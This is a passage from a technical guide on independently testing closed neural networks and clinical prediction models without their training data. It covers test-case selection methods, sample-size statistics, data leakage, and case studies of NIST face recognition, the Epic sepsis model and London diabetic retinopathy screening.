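The samples are small, so a difference of one or two pictures means little. But even at ψ = 0.6, a fifth of the digit failures and about a third of the CIFAR-10 failures were invalid. These pictures are at most 32 pixels wide, and a generator can make many more kinds of mistakes in street scenes. Someone therefore has to check that each generated failure is valid before the tester reports it.

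Making pictures more like the average is also risky for this tester, because the unusual pictures may matter most. A generator trained mostly on pictures of people on foot will tend to make its pedestrians look more like people on foot.

### Scoring pictures by their distance from the training data

A tester may have thousands of new photographs and too little money to label them all. The tester can start with the photographs least like the training data, because the network is more likely to make mistakes on them. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018) describes *surprise adequacy*, a score for how much an input differs from the training data.

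The software runs a picture through the network and records the values of the neurons in one layer. It does the same for the training pictures and measures how far apart the values are. In the distance-based version, as *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (2022) describes it, the score is a ratio:

$$\text{surprise} = \frac{d_{\text{same}}}{d_{\text{other}}}$$

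The score is d_same divided by d_other, where d_same is the distance from the new picture to the nearest training picture of the same class, and d_other is the distance from that training picture to the nearest one of any other class. Distances of 2 and 8 give a score of 0.25, while distances of 6 and 8 give 0.75, so the second picture is more surprising. Another version estimates how densely the training pictures surround the new one and gives a high score to a picture in a sparse region.

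Computing the surprise adequacy score requires both the network's weights and its training data. *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy* (2020) applied the score to an industrial driving network. An outside tester of such a network would probably need an agreement to get either.

#### DANDI

In *DANDI*, Kim and Yoo (2025) replace the training pictures with pictures from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. They prompt it with "A real image of" followed by the name of each class, run the generated pictures through the network, and calculate the density-based score from them. The tester still needs the network's internal values.

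They then compared how the original and substitute scores ranked the test pictures. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.881 for CIFAR-10 and 0.852 for the 15 of ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes that they used. For individual classes, it ranged from 0.712 for frogs to 0.969 for cats, both in CIFAR-10.

Kim and Yoo also randomly changed the networks' weights and checked whether the highest-ranked pictures could reveal the damage. With 30 pictures per class, the original ranking revealed it in 11 of the 15 ImageNet classes and the substitute ranking in 12. The substitute was about as useful as the training data in this experiment.

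The method can go wrong when a prompt describes a broader category than the dataset's label. CIFAR-10's truck class includes only large trucks, not pickups, but the prompt "a truck" covers both. When the researchers changed the prompt to "a big truck", the rank correlation rose from 0.783 to 0.820. A tester of the pedestrian detector would likewise need to know what the developer counted as a pedestrian, which is another reason to ask for the labelling instructions.

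The generated pictures were also easier to classify than real ones. The CIFAR-10 network classified 82.6 per cent of them correctly, compared with 77.1 per cent of the test pictures. For ImageNet food, the figures were 91.9 and 79.1 per cent. Kim and Yoo use the generated pictures only as a reference for the scores. A tester who used them as the test set would probably overestimate the network's accuracy.

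A high DANDI score does not show what the developer's data contained. If the tester prompts for "a pedestrian", most of the generated pictures will probably show people on foot, and a photograph of a wheelchair user may get a high score. The score would be the same for the same network even if the developer had trained on thousands of photographs of wheelchair users and discarded the records. A high score is therefore only a reason to label the photograph early. Kim and Yoo tested public collections of common objects, and the correlation could be much lower for a developer with unusual data. They also tested only classifiers, so someone would have to adapt the method for a detector that returns boxes.

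### Choosing pictures from the network's outputs

The tester can also choose pictures without any substitute for the training data. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *DeepGD*, use the probabilities that a classifier gives to its classes. They calculate its uncertainty about each picture as

$$\xi = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

where pᵢ is the probability of class i. If a network with two classes gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 0.18. If it gives both 0.5, the score is 0.5, the highest possible for two classes.

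DeepGD uses a search program to find pictures that the tested network is uncertain about and that also differ from one another, because choosing by uncertainty alone could waste money on labeling near copies. It measures how varied a set is by using a public network to describe the content of each picture, and people label only the set that the search selects.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues wanted to find different faults instead of the same fault many times. They grouped similar wrong answers and counted each group as one fault, so their fault counts are estimates. The table shows how many faults each method found with 100 images, as a share of the most that 100 images could have revealed. The ranges cover six combinations of network and image collection.

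| How the pictures were chosen | Faults found, per cent | Needs training data |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 10–14 | No |
| Neuron coverage methods | 4–25 | Some versions |
| Surprise adequacy | 13–42 | Yes |
| Uncertainty only | 28–56 | No |
| DeepGD | 39–59 | No |

Lacking the training data was hardly a disadvantage for this task. DeepGD outperformed both versions of surprise adequacy in all six combinations, even though they had access to the training data and the weights. It beat the best of the simpler methods by at most 4 percentage points, and part of the benefit came from uncertainty alone.

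DeepGD needs the output probabilities, so it does not work if the product returns only its final answer. It can also miss mistakes that the network makes with high confidence. If the detector gives a high probability that a wheelchair user is part of the background, the picture gets a low uncertainty score, and DeepGD could select it only for the variety it adds. The networks in the study were only 82.9 to 88 per cent accurate, partly because the researchers deliberately trained some of them less well than they could. Results might differ for a more accurate product.

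Whichever method the tester uses, the chosen pictures are harder than ordinary ones, so a detector that fails on 40 of 100 such pictures does not necessarily fail on 40 per cent of pedestrians. To estimate a miss rate, the tester needs a separate random sample.

### Deciding the right answer

For most new photographs, the test oracle is a person who draws a box around each pedestrian. People make mistakes. Mozumder and colleagues checked ten face pictures that the original labellers had marked as showing glasses and wavy hair, but that the researchers' classifiers had rejected. One showed no glasses and four showed no wavy hair. At least two people should therefore label the important pictures independently, following the rules in the specification.

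#### Metamorphic tests

A metamorphic test checks whether the network's answers to two related inputs follow a rule, such as the earlier rule that adding snow should not change the answer. The tester does not need to know the right answer for either input.

Some changes to a picture should change the answer in a predictable way. If the tester mirrors a street picture from left to right, each box the detector draws should move to the mirrored position. In an image 1,920 pixels wide, a box that runs from pixel 600 to pixel 660 should move to between 1,260 and 1,320. If the box disappears, at least one of the two answers is wrong. The tester can apply this check to a million unlabelled pictures. Other changes need more care. For example, heavy artificial rain could hide a person completely, and the box should then disappear.

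Metamorphic tests are also useful for the collision networks, because an input is just five numbers but the right advisory is hard to determine. If the specification treats left and right alike, a mirrored encounter should produce the mirrored advisory. The tester must also mirror the previous advisory, which can mean switching to another of the 45 networks.

But a network can be consistently wrong. If the detector never finds wheelchair users, it draws no box around them in the original picture or the mirrored one, so it passes the test.

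#### A second network

The tester can also compare the network with another one that does the same job. If one detector finds a person somewhere and the other does not, at least one is wrong, and someone can look at the picture to decide which. DeepXplore works this way, but Dola and colleagues note that it needs several networks trained on the same dataset. A tester without that dataset has to buy a second detector, use a public one or train one on other pictures.

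It may even help if the two detectors were trained on different data, as it does when a second network serves as the specification. But they will probably still share some mistakes, since many street datasets contain few wheelchair users. If both detectors miss the same person, comparing their outputs won't reveal the mistake.

A sensible procedure is to run both automatic checks on all the pictures and have people examine every disagreement. They should also label a random sample of the pictures on which everything agreed, because errors that both networks share appear only there.

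### Tests supplied by the developer

Developers sometimes offer to deliver a set of tests with the network. *On Functional Test Generation for Deep Neural Network IPs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes such a set for customers with black-box access. The developer chooses a few inputs, records the network's outputs, encrypts both and sends them to the customer. The customer runs the inputs and compares the outputs with the developer's. If any differ, someone has changed the network in transit.

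Tests can reveal a changed parameter only if the change affects the output for at least one of them. Luo and colleagues say that an image "activates" a parameter if a small change to that parameter would alter the output. They measured this for a network that reads digits and another that classifies CIFAR-10 images, using 1,000 each of training images, ImageNet photographs and random noise images. Training images activated on average 46 per cent of the parameters in the digit network and 36 per cent in the CIFAR-10 network, while noise activated only 13 and 12 per cent. ImageNet photographs came between the two, so real photographs are a better choice than noise for a customer who has no training images.

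A few well-chosen images can activate most of a network's parameters. For CIFAR-10, 20 selected training images activated 82 per cent of them, but extending the set to 10,000 added only 4 percentage points. Luo and colleagues therefore combined training images with artificial ones designed to activate the remaining parameters, and reached 92 per cent with 30 tests.

They then tampered with the networks 10,000 times for each type of attack. With 20 tests, the customer would have detected 87.2 per cent of the attacks that changed a single bias in the CIFAR-10 network, and 89.0 per cent of those that made small changes to many parameters. With 50 tests, the figures were 95.7 and 97.3 per cent.

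These tests cannot show that the network meets its specification, because the expected outputs come from the network itself. For each test input xᵢ, the customer checks only that

$$f_{\text{received}}(x_i) = f_{\text{recorded}}(x_i)$$

If the expected outputs are recorded from the network itself, an unchanged network passes every test, however bad it is. Suppose one test is a photograph of a wheelchair user whom the detector misses. The recorded output is "no box", the delivered detector also returns no box, and the test passes. If the developer later repairs the detector to find the person, the test fails until someone updates the recorded output.

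The same pictures could test the requirement only if someone other than the developer labeled them and replaced the recorded outputs with the right answers. Even then, the developer would have chosen the pictures.

The original tests are still useful for checking that the network in the car is the one the tester examined. A tester who has the weights can make a set of these tests without training data, because the method for generating artificial images starts from blank images and uses only the network. For CIFAR-10, 30 of these artificial images activated 76 per cent of the parameters, compared with 84 per cent for 30 training images. The tester can record the approved network's outputs for the artificial images, then check that the networks in cars from the production line give the same outputs.

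## What does a pass on fresh data show?

Test cases chosen to expose faults show how a network can fail, but not how often it will fail in use. To estimate that, a tester needs new cases drawn at random from the conditions of real use. If the network handles enough of them correctly, the tester can put an upper limit on its failure rate without needing the weights or the training data.

### How many cases does the tester need?

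Suppose a network fails on a share p of the cases it meets in use. It handles one random case correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent cases in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester chooses n so that this probability is at most a small number α:

$$(1-p)^n \le \alpha \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln (1-p)}$$

For a confidence level of 95 per cent, α is 0.05. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or more, the tester divides ln 0.05 by ln 0.999, which gives 2,994.2, so the network must handle 2,995 cases without a failure. For a small failure rate p, the number of cases needed at this confidence level is close to 3/p.

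If the tester allows up to k failures, the calculation adds up the probabilities of getting 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{n-i} \le \alpha$$

The table shows the number of cases needed at 95 per cent confidence. The figures for one and two failures are rounded.

| Failure rate to rule out | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 470 | 630 |
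| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,400 | 63,000 |

The tester has to fix the sample size and the permitted number of failures in advance. Suppose a tester plans for 2,995 cases, sees one failure, and then extends the test to about 4,700 cases because the table permits one failure at that size. A network that fails once in 1,000 cases then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5 to about 8 per cent.

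The 95 per cent describes the test, but people often misread it as the probability that the network is good. That probability also depends on which networks developers submit. If 80 of 100 submitted networks are bad and fail once in 1,000 cases, and the other 20 are good and fail once in 100,000, about 4 bad networks and 19 good ones will pass with no failures, so about one in six of the networks that pass is bad.

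#### The pedestrian detector

The buyer requires 99 per cent confidence that the pedestrian detector misses no more than 1 person in 100. According to the formula, the detector must therefore detect 459 people without a miss. This test needs little data, but a detector that misses only 1 person in 200, half the permitted rate, would still fail it nine times out of ten.

A larger test that permits some misses is fairer. With about 2,000 people and up to 10 misses allowed, the same detector passes a little more than half the time. With about 4,500 people and up to 30 misses allowed, it passes about 95 per cent of the time. All three tests protect the buyer equally well against a detector that misses 1 person in 100. The extra pictures protect the developer from an unlucky result, so the two sides may want to agree on who pays for them.

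Rare groups need their own samples. If one person in 200 uses a wheelchair, a random sample of 2,995 people will include about 15 wheelchair users. Even if the detector finds all 15, the tester can rule out only a miss rate above 18 per cent for them, at 95 per cent confidence. To check the 1-in-100 limit for wheelchair users at 99 per cent confidence, the tester needs at least 459 of them. A random sample would need about 92,000 people to include that many, so it is easier to look for wheelchair users separately and report their miss rate on its own.

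### Very rare failures

The number of test cases needed grows in proportion to 1/p, so sampling becomes impractical for the failure rates that aviation demands. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives the example of a system that is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails about once in 10 billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

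Engineers can also test a program, repair each fault they find, and predict the final failure rate from how quickly faults become rarer. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. For one, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. The method suits neural networks even less, because repairing a fault by retraining produces a new network.

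Faster testing helps with some systems. If a system receives ten inputs per second, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours allows about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. To check this at 95 per cent confidence, a tester would need about 10¹⁵ inputs. A computer running a million inputs per second through a small network, such as one of the collision networks, would finish in 34 years, and a hundred such computers would need about four months. But each answer needs checking, and the tester doesn't have the lookup table. The inputs would also have to occur as often as in real flights, and nobody knows the frequency of rare encounters that precisely.

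For the pedestrian detector, people have to check the answers. To rule out a miss rate of 1 in 10 million, the tester would need about 30 million labelled pedestrians. At ten seconds per label, the labelling would take one person about 42 years of work.

A developer might instead combine two detectors, each of which misses 1 person in 1,000, and claim that both miss the same person only once in a million. The claim holds only if their failures are independent. Butler and Finelli reject this assumption for separately written programs, because nobody can confirm it by experiment at such low rates. Two detectors trained on similar street scenes may well miss the same wheelchair users. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". A test on fresh data can show a failure rate below 1 in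 100 or 1 in 1,000, but not below 1 in a billion.

### The mix of cases in real use

The formula assumes that the tester draws cases as often as they occur in use, so the tester has to know the operational profile. If the network fails at a rate pᵢ in condition i, and that condition makes up a share wᵢ of real use, the overall failure rate is:

$$p = \sum_i w_i\, p_i$$

Suppose the detector misses 4 per cent of people in low sun and 0.4 per cent of everyone else. The tester photographs mostly around midday, so only 5 per cent of the people in the test appear in low sun. The expected miss rate in the test is 0.58 per cent, and with a large enough sample the detector will almost certainly pass. The buyer's customers drive mainly to and from work, and a quarter of the people they meet appear in low sun. For them, the detector misses 1.3 per cent of people, which is above the limit.

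If the tester records the conditions of every picture and the buyer later supplies a better profile, the tester can put the new shares into the equation and recalculate the overall rate without taking new pictures. However, each condition needs enough cases for its own estimate, and the tester can only separate the results by conditions that somebody recorded.

The profile can also change after the test. A detector tested in one city may go on sale in another, where more people cycle or wear long coats. The result is still correct for the first city but may not hold in the second, so the test report should state the places, dates and conditions that the result covers.

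### Independent cases

The formula also assumes that each case is an independent trial. Pictures from a moving car can easily break this assumption, because consecutive frames show the same person against the same background.

Suppose a tester takes 30 frames from each of 100 video clips, with a different pedestrian in each clip, and the detector finds the person in all 3,000 frames. If the frames were independent, this result would rule out a miss rate above 0.1 per cent. But if the detector always succeeds or fails on a whole clip, the tester has only 100 independent cases, which rule out only a miss rate above 3 per cent.

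Most clips will lie between these extremes. Statisticians estimate how many independent cases a sample is worth with the formula

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where m is the number of frames in each clip and ρ measures how strongly the results within a clip agree, from 0 for independent frames to 1 for identical results. With a ρ of 0.2, the 3,000 frames are worth about 440 independent ones. But the tester has to estimate ρ from the failures, and a test without failures provides no information about it. It is safer to count clips or to use one frame from each.

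Clips can be related too. A hundred clips from one street on one morning share the same light, buildings and perhaps passers-by. The tester should spread the recordings over many places and days, and count all the clips from one place as a single case if the detector's results on them tend to agree.

### Data leakage

Even a large sample of independent cases from the right streets can give a false result if it includes cases from the training data (data leakage), because the network may have memorised their answers.

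Suppose the specification permits an error rate of 1.5 per cent and the network's true error rate on new cases is 2 per cent, so it should fail. If 30 per cent of the test cases were in the training data and the network gets all of them right, the tester will measure:

$$0.7 \times 2\% + 0.3 \times 0\% = 1.4\%$$

The network passes. A larger test set with the same share of memorised cases would make the tester more confident in this misleading result. With 100,000 cases and a measured error rate of 1.4 per cent, the tester would be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 1.46 per cent. In this example, the expected measured rate falls below the limit whenever more than 25 per cent of the test cases are memorised.

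Test cases can reach the developer in many ways. The tester may download pictures from a public collection that the developer also downloaded. A hospital may have sold its scans to the developer years ago and forgotten. A buyer may have sent sample recordings to several suppliers before choosing one, then given the same recordings to the tester.

A tester with the training data could compare it with the test data. Software can find identical files quickly and look for near copies, such as a cropped version of the same photograph. The tester could also compare patient ID numbers or the places and times of recordings. None of this is possible without the training data, unless the developer agrees to one of the cryptographic checks described in the next section.

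#### New data

The simplest protection is to collect the test data after training has ended. The developer delivers the final network, and the tester records a digital fingerprint of the file before anyone takes the test pictures. A picture taken in June cannot have been in the training data of a network finished in May. The tester must make sure the developer does not update the network in between.

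Hospitals can test a model on fresh data using ordinary patient records. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a model trained on patients from January to May 2023 on patients who arrived between March and August 2024. They report no overlap between the two groups, and their confidence intervals account for patients with several hospital visits.

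New photographs can still be related to the training data. One may show a crossing that appears in thousands of training images, or the eye of a patient whose earlier scans the developer owns. Whether this matters depends on the operating domain. If a car will only drive in the city where the training images were taken, familiar crossings are part of real use. If the buyer plans to sell the car across the country, the tester should photograph places where the developer has never recorded, and will have to ask the developer which places those are.

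#### Sequestered data

Collecting new data for every test is expensive. A testing organisation can instead keep one set hidden from all developers and use it repeatedly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did this in its 2006 test of face recognition programs. Its web page *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* describes sequestered data as "data not previously seen by the researchers or developers".

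Hiding the data works only if the tester runs the network on their own computers. If the product is an online service, each test picture goes to the developer, who could store it and train the next version on it. The tester should also keep the locations and selection rules secret, because a developer who knows which district the test will use could collect extra training images there.

A developer can learn a little about the hidden data from each published score. Suppose a developer submits 20 different versions of a network, each with a failure rate exactly at the limit and therefore a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the results are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one version passes. If all 20 versions are tested on the same hidden pictures, their results will be related and that chance will be lower, but the developer can then learn from the scores which changes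 suit those pictures. *Face Recognition Vendor Test FRVT 2018* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2017), the plan for NIST's 2018 test, limited each developer to three submissions in the first phase and two in each of the next two phases.

Sequestered data may also exist outside the testing organisation. For example, a government agency may have kept a photograph private for ten years, but the person in it may have posted a copy on a website. The organisation can control its own copy but usually can't trace all the others.

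#### Statistical tests for training data

A tester can also look for signs of leakage in the network's outputs. Networks are often more confident about pictures they trained on, and researchers use this to guess whether a particular picture was in the training data, a method called membership inference.

High confidence alone is weak evidence that a picture was in the training data, because a network is also confident about easy pictures it has never seen. The stronger versions of the method estimate what a network would output with and without a given picture in its training data. To do this, researchers train many substitute networks on data similar to the developer's, which the tester may not have. A product that returns only boxes also provides very little of the information the method needs.

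The results are also hard to use. Suppose a method recognises 10 per cent of the memorised pictures and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. If 300 of 10,000 test pictures leaked, it will flag about 30 of them, along with about 97 that did not leak, and miss the other 270. Deleting every flagged picture would therefore remove only about a tenth of the leaked ones, and if the method flagged nothing, the tester still could not conclude that the test set was clean.

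The tester could also compare the network's error rate on the suspected test set with its error rate on new pictures of the same kind. In the earlier example, the rate would be 1.4 per cent on the old set and 2 per cent on the new one. The tester would need about 5,700 pictures in each set to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference. A difference could also mean that the new pictures are harder. A tester with that many new pictures can instead use them as the test set and discard the old one.

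### NIST's tests of face recognition

NIST has tested face recognition software since 2000, and its tests show how an independent body can evaluate many closed systems at once. Under the plan by Grother and colleagues, a developer sends a compiled program, which NIST runs without needing the source code or training data. Developers first run a small package of checks to confirm that the program gives the same outputs on NIST's computers as on their own.

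In the 2018 test, each program had to search a large collection of faces for the person in a new photograph. The plan defines two error rates. A program makes a false negative if the person is in the collection but does not appear among its leading candidates with a high enough score. It makes a false positive if the person is not in the collection but the program returns someone anyway. Raising the minimum score reduces false positives but increases false negatives. A single accuracy figure would not show this trade-off, so NIST plots one rate against the other for every possible minimum score.

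The NIST test covered 127 algorithms and 30.2 million photographs. NIST publishes the results under the developer's name with a version label, which should let a buyer match the tested program to a product. The label matters because developers may submit prototypes, whose results don't necessarily apply to the version on sale.

In a 2019 study of demographic differences, NIST tested nearly 200 face recognition algorithms from nearly 100 developers on more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people. NIST reported that accuracy varied widely between groups for most of the algorithms. A developer could have published a good average figure for one of these algorithms without mentioning the differences. NIST could find them because its image collections were large enough to give separate results for each group.

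A large hidden collection is also useful when conditions change. During the Covid-19 pandemic, NIST used software to draw masks on photographs it already had and measured the effect on both kinds of error. By November 2020, it had results for 152 algorithms. This was much faster than photographing people again, although drawn masks may differ from real ones. NIST has since split the programme into one part for recognising people and another for analysing face images, and developers can still submit programs.

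### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals often buy prediction models without seeing how the developer trained them. One of the most widely used comes from Epic Systems, an American supplier of patient-record software, and warns staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The original version was a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted inputs, and its successor combines many decision trees. Neither is a neural network, but a hospital checking the original version has to work without the training data, as the outside tester does.

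Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the original version on records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 7 per cent of the stays. Their main measure was the area under the curve, the probability that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. This is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

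The result was 0.63, whereas Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. At the alert level the researchers examined, the model missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases and raised alerts for 18 per cent of all hospital stays. In 1,000 stays that included 70 patients with sepsis, it would therefore raise alerts for about 180 stays, and about 23 of those would be for patients with sepsis.

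According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would reduce false alarms and suit doctors and nurses better. That is a fair reply to the concern about the number of alerts, but it does not explain the area under the curve of 0.63, which does not depend on the threshold.

The two sides had also used different test oracles. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The patients differed as well, because Epic had developed the model with records from three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The Michigan result shows that the model did poorly at that hospital under a clinical definition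 of sepsis, but not how much of the gap came from the definition and how much from the patients.

In a later test that used only data from before a patient received treatment or medical tests, the Epic sepsis model did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. This suggests that its predictions had partly relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. In another study, the model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A buyer who relied on a test at one hospital could therefore have badly misjudged how the model would perform at another.

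#### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. The visits came from the period immediately after each system installed the model, so they took place after its training.

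| | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| New version, Epic's own tests | 0.83–0.86 |
| New version, independent test | 0.82–0.92 |
| Original version, same independent test | 0.65–0.84 |

The developer's claim held up this time, but the table leaves out several things a hospital would need to know. The score at which the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's alert threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of cases, between one in eight and one in four flagged visits involved sepsis.

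The researchers also discarded scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, as Epic recommended. This removed between 10 and 30 per cent of the sepsis cases, depending on the health system. The measured performance does not apply to those patients, who became ill quickly and may need help most. A tester who accepts a developer's exclusions should report how many cases those exclusions remove.

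What counted as a case also made a large difference. The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, and the median patient at Michigan had 93 scores. If each visit is one case, the model is counted as detecting sepsis when any score before onset is high enough. When Wong and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether each score predicted sepsis within four hours, the area under the curve fell to between 0.75 and 0.86, and only 2 to 4 per cent of high scores were followed by sepsis in that time.

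Dutta and colleagues show that a model's measured performance can depend heavily on the oracle. They tested the new version on 198,494 visits in another health system, using three established definitions of sepsis. The model's scores didn't change, but the number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the area under the curve was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition. If a specification required 0.9 for sepsis without defining sepsis, this model would pass under one definition and fail under the other two, so the developer and the buyer could disagree about whether it met the specification.

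### Retinal screening in London

People with diabetes need regular eye photographs because the disease can damage the retina. In England, trained staff grade more than 12 million of these photographs a year. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025), in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, tested whether commercial systems could do part of this grading.

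The researchers invited 25 companies, and eight took part. The systems ran on the researchers' secure server and processed about 1.2 million images from 202,886 screening visits in north-east London in 2021 and 2022. The companies could not access the human grades, which were stored separately. The researchers state that none of the systems had been trained on these images, but they could not confirm this by checking the training data. The companies had 15 months to submit their systems, so the protection against training on the images came more from controlling access to them than from when they were taken.

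The table gives the results for the 201,438 visits with complete grades. Sensitivity is the share of patients with disease serious enough for referral whom the system flagged. The false-alarm rate is the share of patients without such disease whom it flagged.

| System | Sensitivity, per cent | False alarms, per cent | All visits flagged, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7 | 69.5 | 73.5 |
| EyeArt | 98.2 | 39.8 | 48.5 |
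| Eyecheckup | 95.8 | 60.1 | 64.9 |
| OphtAI | 89.8 | 25.5 | 34.1 |
| DRISTi | 87.2 | 44.0 | 49.8 |
| Remidio | 87.0 | 19.1 | 28.3 |
| MONA | 84.2 | 13.5 | 22.8 |
| Retmarker | 83.7 | 24.6 | 32.7 |

All eight systems had the European CE mark for medical devices or were waiting for it, but they would perform very differently in a hospital. NEC's system would miss few patients but leave almost three-quarters of the visits for people to grade. MONA's would leave less than a quarter and miss more patients. Most of the missed cases were mild. Each system caught between 95.8 and 99.5 per cent of cases of the most advanced form of the disease.

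England requires human graders to catch more than 85 per cent of referable cases. Six systems met this standard, and MONA and Retmarker fell just short. The sample included 24,479 referable cases, which was large enough to be sure of this. MONA's 95 per cent confidence interval was 83.7 to 84.7 per cent. With 500 cases, the interval would have run from about 81 to 87 per cent, too wide to show whether MONA met the standard.

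The researchers had planned the size of the study around the rarest group, visits involving the most advanced disease, which made up only about one in 100. They calculated that they would need 200,000 visits to compare the results between the three main ethnic groups.

The table's last column includes visits that the human graders marked as ungradable, usually because the photographs were too poor, but the sensitivity and false-alarm columns exclude them. A screening programme has to refer these patients too. When Rudnicka and colleagues counted these visits as cases to be flagged, MONA's sensitivity fell from 84.2 to 75.2 per cent, while NEC's fell only from 98.7 to 95.9. The buyer has to specify what a system should do with an unreadable image, because the ranking of two systems can depend on it.

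Human graders also make mistakes, and earlier research found that they miss 2 to 4 per cent of referable cases. In the London programme, a more senior grader checked every visit where the first grader had found disease, but only 10 per cent of the others. If a system flags a patient whose disease the grader missed, the flag counts as a false alarm. When a system catches over 98 per cent of the recorded cases, the grading errors may be as large as the system errors the test is meant to measure.

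Finally, the eight systems may be better than the market as a whole. Rudnicka and colleagues point out that other companies may have declined to take part because they feared poor results. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* reports that several developers also declined or did not reply when researchers organised another comparison, of four commercial systems. A buyer can avoid this problem by making an independent test a condition of the purchase.

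### Finding the cause of a failure

A test on fresh data can locate a weakness without explaining it. In the London study, MONA caught 90 per cent of referable cases among people under 30 but only 76 per cent among those aged 75 or over. The researchers think poor images are the likely reason for such differences, since many older people have cataracts or small pupils, and human graders also did worse with them. But the developer may have trained the system on too few older eyes, or the signs of disease may look different in old age.

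The repair depends on which explanation is right. Clinics can take better photographs if the images are the problem, but if the training data is at fault, the developer has to collect more examples and train again.

The tester can make some progress alone, for example by comparing old and young patients whose photographs are equally sharp. If the gap disappears, image quality is probably the cause. The Michigan researchers did something similar with the sepsis model. They removed the data from after treatment had begun and found a likely reason for the model's earlier scores. Such experiments require only new data and a good guess about what to change.

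If the gap remains among equally sharp photographs, the tester cannot tell from the outputs whether the developer had 50 images of older patients or 50,000. The developer could count those images in an afternoon, then train a second network with more of them to see whether the gap closes. Without that information, the tester can still report the size of the gap and the patients it affects, and the buyer can keep human graders for people over 75.

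## Can claims about the training data be checked without handing it over?

A developer can answer many questions about its training data without releasing any of it, but the tester can't easily tell whether the answers are true.

| Question | Who could answer it | Why the tester might believe the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the data cover the operating domain? | The developer, by counting examples for each condition | The tester wrote the counting program, or the developer proves the count |
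| Did the data include any test cases? | The developer and the tester together, since each holds one of the two sets | Both can check the comparison |
| Did this network come from this data? | The developer, who ran the training | The developer recorded the training as it happened, or proves each step |

The answer to the last question affects the other two, because a developer could show the tester an excellent dataset and deliver a network trained on a worse one.

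### Documents

The easiest option is for the developer to describe the training data in a data card. For the pedestrian detector, the developer might write that 400 of the 100,000 training images show wheelchair users and that all the images come from two cities. The tester could then photograph other cities and plan extra tests with wheelchair users.

The tester has to take the developer's word for everything in such a document, and *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) observes that developers' model cards tend to make general claims about training data that nobody can verify. Even an accurate figure can mislead, because the 400 images could all be frames from one video of one person. The tester should also ask how many different people and places the images show.

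### Samples, totals and artificial copies

A developer may offer part of its data, a table of totals, or an artificial copy. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, measured how much such limited access distorts an audit. They simulated an auditor who tested whether each of two models treated two racial groups differently. One model predicted which of 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia would reoffend. The other predicted public health insurance coverage from 221,702 New York survey records.

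The researchers compared three levels of access. In the first, the auditor received only the total numbers of right and wrong predictions for each group. In the second, the auditor had individual records and the model's predictions. In the third, the auditor had records but no predictions, and had to train a substitute model from a description of the original.

Zaccour and colleagues first ran each audit with complete data and calculated a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the groups. They then degraded the data and counted how often the new result fell inside that interval. The ranges below cover both datasets, each with a small and a large difference between the groups.

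| What the auditor received | Inside the interval, with predictions, per cent | Inside the interval, without predictions, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent of the records | 64–72 | 65–70 |
| Records with 1 per cent of important values missing for the disadvantaged group | 49–95 | Under 1–65 |
| Artificial records | Under 1–7 | Under 1–8 |

A result outside the interval rarely changed the auditor's conclusion when the sample was reasonable and the records were complete. The artificial records were far worse. PrivBayes, one of the programs that generated them, always made the groups look equally treated, whether or not they were.

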